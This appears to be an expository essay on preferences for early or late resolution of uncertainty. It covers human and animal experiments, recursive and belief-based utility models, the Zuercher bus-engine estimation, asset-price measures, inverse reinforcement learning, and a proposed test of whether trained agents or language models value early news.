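Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether people dislike getting news in parts. Gul and colleagues describe one by Zimmermann (2015) in which people won if the sum of three dice was high enough. Forty-five percent wanted all three dice rolled on the first day, 31 percent wanted one rolled each day for three days, and 24 percent wanted all three rolled on the third day. Lee and colleagues cite a later experiment by Falk and Zimmermann in which people preferred to learn all at once whether they would get an electric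 shock. People may be happier to get news gradually when it is about a possible pleasure than when it is about a possible pain.

### Skewed news

Suppose a person has an even chance of winning a prize. One source of news has a one in four chance of revealing that they have won, and otherwise lowers their chance of winning to one third. A second source has a one in four chance of revealing that they have lost, and otherwise raises their chance of winning to two thirds. Economists call the first source positively skewed and the second negatively skewed.

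Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023) found that people preferred positively skewed news overall in an experiment where they started with an even chance of winning. According to Lee and colleagues, their subjects also preferred gradual news to hearing everything late in more than 70 percent of cases.

This is hard to reconcile with the box experiment, where most students with a strict preference chose the gradual version when it gave decisive bad news and partial good news. Gul and colleagues point out that the experiments used different odds and asked different questions. Their students chose between gradual and immediate news, while people in a test of skewness choose between two kinds of partial news. But that difference doesn't remove the problem for the theory. When I applied the peak-trough formula that fits the four box majorities to the two sources above, it gave the negatively skewed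 one a higher value.

### Monkeys, pigeons and a learning model

*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) reports the best-known animal experiment. Monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one, and a few seconds later received a large or a small amount of water. One target was followed by a symbol that showed which amount was coming, and the other by a symbol unrelated to the amount. The choice had no effect on the water, but the monkeys came to prefer the informative target. They also preferred to get the information sooner.

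Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from dopamine neurons during the task. Many neuroscientists think these neurons signal *reward prediction errors*, the differences between the reward an animal expected and what it now expects or receives. Reinforcement learning algorithms use the same kind of signal to update their value estimates. The neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information, and their response to information was related to how strongly the monkey preferred it. A standard learner that estimates expected reward would value the two targets equally, so it can't explain either result.

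The monkeys may have had a hidden use for the news, such as getting ready to drink. This is hard to rule out for water, but it is a less plausible explanation when animals lose food by choosing information. In *Suboptimal choice behavior by pigeons*, Stagner and Zentall (2010) offered pigeons one option that led to food 20 percent of the time and another that led to food 50 percent of the time. After the first option, a signal showed for certain whether food was coming, while the signals after the second were uninformative. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, though it gave them less than half as much food, a loss that preparation could make up for only if it were extremely valuable.

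*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya et al., 2016) explains such choices with a reinforcement learning model in which waiting for a reward is itself pleasant. Suppose an animal has a 50% chance of a reward, and looking forward to a guaranteed reward is worth 0.4. If the pleasure is proportional to the probability of the reward, waiting without news is worth 0.2. With early news, the wait is worth 0.4 half of the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 0.2, so anticipation alone doesn't make the animal want information.

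The model adds that a prediction error increases the pleasure of anticipation. If good news raises this pleasure by half, to 0.6, early news makes the wait worth 0.3 on average, and the animal prefers early news. The surprise of bad news has little effect because there is no reward to look forward to, although the model can include dread when the bad outcome is itself unpleasant. A large enough boost can also explain why a pigeon accepts less food, since a rare signal that food is certain is a big surprise.

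If the preference for early news comes from anticipation, it should grow with the wait for the reward. Iigaya and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with people, who wanted advance information more when they had to wait longer. This result supports the anticipation model but doesn't rule out recursive utility, since discounting can also make an agent's preference for early news grow with the delay.

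Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2024) compared people and monkeys directly in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* and found that both species weigh information against reward in similar ways. Neurons in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, carried a signal that combined the two and influenced the monkeys' choices. The similarity between the species makes it less likely that the human results come only from misunderstood instructions.

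### Feelings about beliefs

Economists have also tried to explain these choices through feelings. In a 2001 theory, Caplin and Leahy describe a person whose state of mind today depends on current consumption and on the odds they face tomorrow. The person maximises the expected utility of these states of mind.

For a single prize, we can write the feeling during the wait as a(p), where p is the current chance of winning. The convexity test applies to the curve a, and an experimenter could try to measure the feeling separately. A convex curve fits people who want a single result early. The curve can bend differently for a medical result than for a cash prize, so the theory also allows for people who avoid frightening news.

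However, feelings about current odds can't explain the box experiment. If we add up a(p) over time, the two problems with gradual news still differ only in that one has a 1 and a 0 where the other has two halves, so any curve a gives the same choice in both.

In Dillenberger and Collin Raymond's more general model of belief-based utility, a person gets utility from final outcomes and from each pair of beliefs before and after news, so they can also care about how their odds change. The suspense and surprise model is one special case, but other cases treat good and bad news asymmetrically.

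For example, suppose the pleasure from a rise in the chance of winning equals the square root of the rise, and the pain from a fall equals the square root of the fall. Small changes then have a large effect for their size. With one prize, the gradual version scores 0.08 and the immediate version −0.11; with two prizes, the scores are −0.08 and 0.11. This person enjoys the small rise from one third to one half and dislikes the small fall from two thirds to one half, so they make the majority choice in both problems.

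The same rule predicts indifference when all the boxes open together, because the change in belief is the same whether they open now or two minutes later. It therefore needs an extra assumption, such as more weight on early feelings, to explain why about 65 percent of those with a preference wanted to know sooner. It also predicts a preference for negatively skewed news at even odds, so, like peak-trough utility, it has trouble explaining Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond's result. Lee and colleagues note that several theories based on feelings or beliefs can explain a weaker preference for gradual news for probabilities than for money, but not a reversal of that preference.

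Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer describe a case that more directly separates feelings about current odds from Kreps–Porteus preferences. A patient takes a genetic test on 1 October and will get the result on the afternoon of the 15th. The test works only in people with a certain blood enzyme, and the patient can have the enzyme checked on the 8th or on the morning of the 15th. On its own, the enzyme check gives no information about the patient's health, only about whether the genetic result will be informative.

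A patient who cares only about the odds of being ill doesn't care about the date of the enzyme check. A Kreps–Porteus patient may care, because the check settles part of the uncertainty about what they will later learn. Someone who doesn't care about the date of the check but does care whether both results arrive on the 8th or the 15th can't have Kreps–Porteus preferences.

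## Can a timing preference be inferred from what an agent does?

The researchers who tested people and animals could control when the news arrived, but someone who only watches an agent usually can't. If the news comes on the same schedule whatever the agent does, agents with opposite timing preferences can make the same choices.

### Three agents that look alike

The agent with the squared aggregator, z + v², prefers early news, and the agent with the square-root aggregator, z + √v, prefers late news. A third agent, with the linear aggregator z + v, doesn't care when the news arrives. As before, each receives nothing at date 0 and some payoff at date 1, and v is the expected payoff.

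Each agent can take either a sure payoff or a fair coin flip that pays 9 or nothing. If the coin lands at date 1, all three agents pick the action with the higher expected payoff, because every aggregator increases in v. They all choose the coin over a sure 4, but not over a sure 5. The agents would still agree whatever amounts and odds an observer chose.

The agents disagree only when the coin can land at date 0, with the payment still at date 1.

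| Agent | Sure payoff as good as the late coin | Sure payoff as good as the early coin |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 4.5 | 6.36 |
| Linear | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Square-root | 4.5 | 2.25 |

With the early coin, the squared agent is the only one of the three to turn down a sure 5, and the square-root agent is the only one to take a sure 4.

Watching only early coins is no better than watching only late ones. The observer would see the squared agent turn down the sure 5 and might conclude that it likes risk. An ordinary expected utility agent that is indifferent to timing, and whose utility is the square of the payoff, would make all the same choices among early coins.

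An observer can tell the three agents apart indirectly, by how they trade sure payoffs between dates. For a sure 4 tomorrow, the squared agent would give up as much as 16 today, the linear agent 4 and the square-root agent 2. An observer who also knows how an agent treats late risks can work out W, which implies a timing preference. Economists derive a timing preference in the same way from estimates of RRA and EIS.

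But this works only if the agent follows the recursive formula. Another agent might add today's payoff to the square of tomorrow's expected payoff, calculated today regardless of when the coin lands. It would make the same choices as the squared agent about risks that resolve late and trade-offs between certain payoffs, but it wouldn't care about timing. To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter has to vary when they learn the outcome.

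### A preference or an unseen action?

Changing the date shows whether an agent wants early news, but not why. Suppose an agent has no preference for early news in itself but can prepare for its payoff. Preparing at level θ makes each unit of payoff worth 2θ and subtracts θ² from the agent's total value. If the news comes late, the agent expects a payoff of 4.5 and does best with θ = 4.5, for a value of 2 × 4.5 × 4.5 − 4.5² = 20.25. If the news comes early, it chooses θ = 9 after heads, for a value of 81, and θ = 0 after tails, for a value of 0, which average to 40.5. The squared agent also values the late coin at 20.25 and the early coin at 40.5, so an observer who can't see θ can't tell the two agents apart.

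The trick works for any convex aggregator, because a convex curve is the upper edge of its tangent lines and each tangent line can stand for one hidden action. Ergin and Sarver prove a more general result for choices with two stages. First a lottery selects a menu of options, then the agent picks an option from the menu, and then that option's own uncertainty resolves. They assume that the agent weakly prefers early news, never prefers a smaller menu, and satisfies independence for the lottery over menus, along with some continuity conditions. They show that such an agent values a menu A as if it computed

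max over θ of [expected value of the best option in A, given θ] − c(θ),

where θ is an action that the agent takes after learning its menu and before the remaining uncertainty resolves, and c(θ) is its cost. The action can affect the agent's tastes as well as their probabilities. The observer can't recover it uniquely, since a likely taste that matters little has the same effect on choices as an unlikely one that matters a lot.

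Which change would help an agent can depend on the hidden action behind its timing preference. In an example from Ergin and Sarver, a student ranks schools a and b and has priority at a. If a rival ranks b first, she gets a regardless of her ranking. If the rival ranks a first, she gets whichever school she ranks higher. She might want to know the rival's ranking before she submits her own because she has to find a house near the right school, and then running the whole match earlier would help. Or she might want to avoid the effort of comparing the schools when her ranking makes no difference. An earlier match wouldn't help with that, but having the students submit their rankings in turn would.

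An observer can take away the later choice to check whether an agent prefers early news only because it saves the effort of thinking about options. If so, the preference will disappear. A Kreps–Porteus agent's timing preference doesn't depend on whether there is a later choice.

A preference for late news is easier to interpret. An agent that makes the best use of a hidden action can't be worse off for hearing sooner, so it would never give anything up to wait. If an agent does give something up to wait, either it uses information badly or it really prefers late news.

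### Harold Zuercher's bus engines

Harold Zuercher managed a fleet of buses and decided when to replace their engines. Economists have studied his decisions since 1987, when John Rust modelled him as maximising expected discounted payoffs. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) fitted a recursive model to the same records and tested whether he was indifferent to when uncertainty was resolved.

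In their model, Zuercher checks an engine's accumulated mileage each month and either replaces the engine at a fixed cost or keeps it and pays for maintenance in proportion to the mileage. The bus earns revenue for each mile it drives that month, and he decides before he knows how many miles that will be. Each option has a random extra payoff that he sees and the economists don't, which explains why he makes different choices at the same mileage.

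Lu and colleagues use an exponential version of Epstein–Zin utility because replacing an engine can make the month's payoff negative, which the usual power version doesn't allow. The parameter ρ describes how willing Zuercher is to shift payoffs between months, and α, together with ρ, describes his attitude to risk. He prefers late resolution if ρ is above α, prefers early resolution if it is below, and is indifferent if they are equal.

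To estimate the model, they guess the parameters, solve the recursion, and simulate how likely he is to replace an engine at each mileage. They then adjust the guess to make his actual decisions as likely as possible. They fix the discount factor at 0.9 and take the replacement cost as known.

| Estimate (standard error) | Timing preference allowed | Indifference imposed |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.102 (0.509) | 0.146 (0.010) |
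| ρ | 0.556 (0.020) | same as α |
| Maintenance cost | 0.108 (0.012) | 0.033 (0.002) |
| Revenue | 0.053 (0.007) | 0.102 (0.083) |
| Log-likelihood | −299.44 | −300.81 |

The estimates suggest that Zuercher preferred late resolution, but the evidence is weak. The test rejects indifference only at the 10 percent level (p = 0.097), and the standard error of α is larger than the gap between α and ρ.

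A bigger problem is that the timing of the news never varies. Lu and colleagues suggest that replacing an engine resolves the uncertainty about its failure sooner. But their estimated model has no engine failures, and Zuercher learns each month's mileage during that month whatever he does. The estimate of his timing preference therefore comes from how α and ρ together affect the probability of replacement as mileage rises, given the exponential formulas. This is the indirect method again, and in the YouTube experiment, attitudes to risk and time did not predict what people would actually pay for early news. Lu and colleagues leave it to future research to establish when such choices identify the parameters.

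Their results are better evidence that a wrong assumption about timing can distort other estimates. Assuming indifference to timing cuts the estimated maintenance cost by more than two-thirds. In their simulations, it also makes an agent that prefers late news look more risk-averse than it is, and an agent that prefers early news look less risk-averse than it is.

The paper also calculates the guaranteed monthly payment that would leave Zuercher as well off as his uncertain revenue. One model gives $120 and the other $61.60, so the assumption about timing preference matters for policy. It isn't clear which model gives the higher figure, because the introduction attributes it to the model with a timing preference and the results section to the model without one.

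### Estimating the preference from asset prices

Ai, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *An Arrow-Pratt Theory of Preference for Early Resolution of Uncertainty*, propose a measure that works like the standard measure of risk aversion. They write recursive utility in the same form as Stanca, with h in place of φ:

V = u + βh⁻¹(E[h(V′)]),

where u is current utility and V′ is the next position's value. Let w be the certainty equivalent of V′, and let A(x) = −h″(x)/h′(x) be the agent's absolute risk aversion at x. Their elasticity of preference for early resolution is

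η = A(w)/β − A(u + βw).

When the risk is small, the gain from hearing the news one period sooner is about ½η times the variance of the value the agent has after hearing it.

For example, suppose A is always 1, β is 0.9 and there is no current utility, so that η = 1/0.9 − 1 = 0.111. A fair coin determines whether the next value is 0 or 0.4. After early news, the agent's value is 0 or 0.36, which has a variance of 0.0324. The formula therefore gives a gain of 0.0018, and the exact gain is 0.00177. The formula is much less accurate for large risks. If the next value is 0 or 4 instead, the formula gives 0.18, but the exact gain is 0.059.

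With Epstein–Zin utility and an EIS of 1, η is (1/β − 1)(RRA − 1). Applying the formula repeatedly in this case reproduces the timing premium in the long-run risk model. With an EIS of 1.5 and an RRA of 10, the formula gives a premium of 33.3 percent, or 30.5 percent after a correction, compared with the exact figure of 31.0 percent.

Ai and colleagues also break the premium down by horizon. Learning the next 20 years of consumption is worth about 5 percent of lifetime consumption, and learning the next 50 years is worth roughly half of the full premium. The other half comes from news about consumption more than 50 years away, which makes the large premia harder to check against people's behaviour.

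One proposed method measures η from market prices in two steps, using announcements that differ in how much they reveal. This is more promising than using ordinary returns, which can be identical with and without a timing preference.

The calculation starts with the extra return that stocks earn on days with major economic announcements. Dividing the average extra log return by the variance of that return, then adding one half, gives G, a measure of how strongly investors dislike risk in their future value.

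Next they look at the few days before the Federal Reserve announces a decision, when investors find out how informative the announcement will be. An informative announcement moves the market more. A portfolio of options whose payoff depends on the variance of the market's return therefore pays more when the announcement will be informative. If investors like early news, this portfolio pays best when they are already better off, so they will hold it only if it earns a premium. If they prefer late news, the premium is negative. Writing X for the variance investors expect on the announcement day, the size of the preference is

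(1/G) × (mean of X ÷ variance of X) × premium.

This is a relative elasticity, which is η multiplied by the investor's level of value. (The derivation drops the factor of ½ from the earlier approximation, so the formula seems to give only half the elasticity.)

The figures in the paper's main text come from calibrated models, not market prices, so they show that the method is consistent with the theory but don't measure how strong investors' preferences are. Estimating that strength from market prices may be difficult because η is small. With an RRA of 10, an EIS of 1 and a monthly β of 0.998, it is only 0.018, and it is smaller still for an announcement that brings news forward by a few days. Investors can also use early news to change their saving, so a positive premium wouldn't show that they value early news for its own sake.

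### What inverse reinforcement learning recovers

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, reversing the usual process of starting with a reward function and looking for good behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is closely related to what economists do with data like Zuercher's. Engineers use it when they can demonstrate a task, such as cleaning a table, but can't easily write down a reward for it. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

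Both fields usually assume that the agent maximises expected discounted reward, partly because this gives a simple formula for its choice probabilities, which lets a program compare candidate reward functions quickly. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and the payoffs the observer can't see follow a particular distribution, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where σ measures how noisy its choices are. This formula doesn't apply in the recursive model of Zuercher's choices, so Lu and colleagues had to simulate the probabilities.

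Behaviour doesn't determine the reward function even when the assumption is true. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that many reward functions lead to identical expert behaviour, so no method can choose between them without further assumptions. For example, we can give every state s a number Φ(s) and add γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward for each action. The additions cancel along every path except for a constant at the start, so the best policy stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in a single fixed environment, rewards are identifiable only up to changes of this kind and changes to the rewards for events that never happen under the observed policy.

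It is risky to infer a timing preference from a reward that a method assigns to an agent, because a later penalty may cancel it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a method could assign a reward of 5 for receiving early news and a penalty of 5.56 at the next step, when the agent leaves that state. The penalty is worth about 5 after discounting, so the two cancel. Someone who saw only the reward would wrongly conclude that the agent likes early news.

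If the agent has a recursive objective and bounded values, then in any one environment some ordinary reward function reproduces its policy. An inferred reward can therefore fit the agent's behavior perfectly and still be wrong, which shows up when the odds change. Suppose the squared agent pays 10 for early news about an even chance of 9, and the inferred reward explains this with a fixed bonus for early news. It predicts that the agent will also pay 10 when the chance is 90 percent, but the agent will refuse, because the news is then worth only 7.29 to it.

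Some recent work drops the assumption that the agent is neutral to risk. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) model an agent that maximises E[U(return)] and try to infer U when the rewards are known. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 euros or nothing. Many people would gamble only if they had already won 1,000 euros. Their choice depends on past rewards, which the usual methods don't allow for.

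A single choice constrains U only loosely. An agent with nothing so far that takes a sure 50 over an even chance of 150 could value 150 at anything up to twice as much as 50. If it then takes a 70 percent chance of 150 over the sure 50, it must value 150 at least 1.43 times as much as 50. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour in one environment can mispredict its behaviour in another, and that demonstrations from several environments reduce the problem.

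A static objective can't represent a timing preference, which is useful for testing whether an agent has one. If an agent gives up reward for news it can't use, its total reward is lower whatever happens, so no increasing utility function of total reward can explain its choice.

### A test for a trained agent

A researcher who controls an agent's environment can vary when the agent learns an outcome. For example, the agent might choose between two doors. Behind either one, it receives 9 with probability q and otherwise nothing, and it has no further decisions to make. A light shows the result immediately if the agent chose the early door, or one step later, when the payment arrives, if it chose the late door.

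The researcher charges a price k, in reward, for the early door. A negative k means the agent has to pay for the late one. If early news is worth D to the agent, and it chooses with the probabilities in the formula above, then

log(share choosing early ÷ share choosing late) = (D − k)/σ.

D is therefore the price at which the agent picks each door half of the time. Without a price, it takes about 200 independent choices to have an 80 percent chance of telling a true share of 60 percent from an even split. Asking for the same choice at several prices and odds gives much more information, because different explanations predict different values of D:

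| Chance of 9 | Expected return | Squared agent | Square-root agent | Fixed habit worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 0 | 7.29 | −0.65 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 20.25 | −0.62 | 5 |
| 90% | 0 | 7.29 | −0.15 | 5 |

The top row, where the outcome is certain, is a useful check. The early light provides no new information about the outcome there, so an agent that still gives something up for it must want it for some other reason.

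The most obvious alternative explanation is that the early news is useful to the agent. The researcher should calculate the best possible expected return behind each door, before the price, and confirm that they are equal. Training should also stop during the test, because an early signal can help an agent that is still learning which choices led to which results. Early news might also save a language model from reasoning about two possible outcomes, and that reasoning is a hidden action if it uses up a limited budget. The test should therefore give a language model nothing to plan for and ensure that extra reasoning leaves it no worse off.

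Memory can also distort the result. An agent that sees the light early might forget it before the payment arrives, especially in versions with a longer wait. The researcher can leave the light on until the payment and show a neutral light behind the late door in the meantime, so neither version requires more memory.

Some agents get a bonus during training for reaching unfamiliar states, and might choose the early light because it is new. To control for this, the researcher can let the agent see both doors many times before the test and add a third door with a sham light. The sham light also comes on early and shows the same colours equally often, but its colours are unrelated to the payment. The difference between what the agent gives up for the real light and for the sham one measures the value of the information, as in the experiment with monkeys.

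The order of the options is easier to control for. The researcher should randomise the doors' order, names and colours, and check that the agent's choice still depends on which door gives the news.

Habits from training are the hardest to rule out. Early information is useful in most tasks, so an agent may have learned to seek it even when it is useless. A crude habit would show up in the top row of the table, but an agent could also have learned that news is more useful when the outcome is more uncertain. The forecaster who had to announce a probability of rain valued perfect news at p(1 − p), and the squared agent's D is 81q(1 − q). The two curves have the same shape, so varying the odds can't separate a well-learned habit from a recursive preference.

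The researcher could instead train three groups of new agents. The first would maximise expected return in tasks where early news helps, the second would maximise expected return in tasks where it never does, and the third would have a recursive objective in the same tasks as the second. If only the first and third groups give up reward for the early light, then habit and objective can each produce the behaviour, and the researcher can look for differences between them. For example, the recursive objective predicts exactly how D should change with the size of the payoff and the length of the wait. The third group would also show whether the test can detect a preference that the researcher knows is there.

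This isn't possible for a large model that someone else has already trained. Training it further to maximise expected return wouldn't settle the question, because that would remove a real preference as well as a habit. A better option is to leave the model's weights unchanged, explain clearly to it that the light can't help, and run it through many episodes in which the light doesn't help. If the model keeps paying for the light, and the amount it pays still follows the recursive pattern when the odds and payoffs are new, it seems reasonable to call this a timing preference, whatever its origin in training.

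### What is known about language models

A short literature search in October 2026 found no direct test of whether language models prefer early or late resolution, though it was too limited to show that none exists. Studies of how models take risks and look for information are relevant but don't answer the question.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports how two GPT models, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek performed on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player repeatedly draws cards from four decks and learns which ones pay off in the long run. Most came close to the performance of standard near-optimal strategies, and they learned faster than people. Of the two good decks, some models leaned towards the one with rare penalties and others towards the one with smaller but more frequent penalties, which suggests that models differ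 in their attitudes to risk. But each draw gives its reward and any penalty straight away, so the task has the same identification problem as Zuercher's engines.

Language models may also look for information just because they are uncertain. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found that the models it tested explored mainly in response to uncertainty. Empowerment, which is how far a choice opens up further possibilities, had little influence. In LLaMA 3.1 70B, a signal closely related to uncertainty appeared in the second layer. When the researchers switched off the neuron most closely related to it, most of the model's attempts became invalid. The neuron may matter for exploration, or switching it off may have damaged the model more generally. Exploration was useful in this task, so a model with this tendency might press "early" out of habit in a test where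 the news is useless.

In the most recent of these studies, *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) tested which information models consider worth having. They gave 11 open-weight models 142 short arguments and 71 possible topics of interest. For each combination, they measured the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the argument was worth pursuing. Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.20 and 0.60. For one argument about multi-party systems, when the topic was opposing collectivism, the probability was at least 0.97 for three models and about zero for three Qwen models. A result for one language model may therefore be weak evidence about another.

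These scores are closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones. De Lima and Yang used them to choose what to ask next in a simulated conversation, but a fixed rule picked the highest-scoring option, and the model never had to give anything up for the information. They also warn that the probabilities may not be comparable between models. A model's choices might show that it values early news more or less than it says it does. To test this, a researcher could ask the model how much it would give up for the early light, offer the two doors at that price in a separate conversation, and see whether it chooses each about half of the time.
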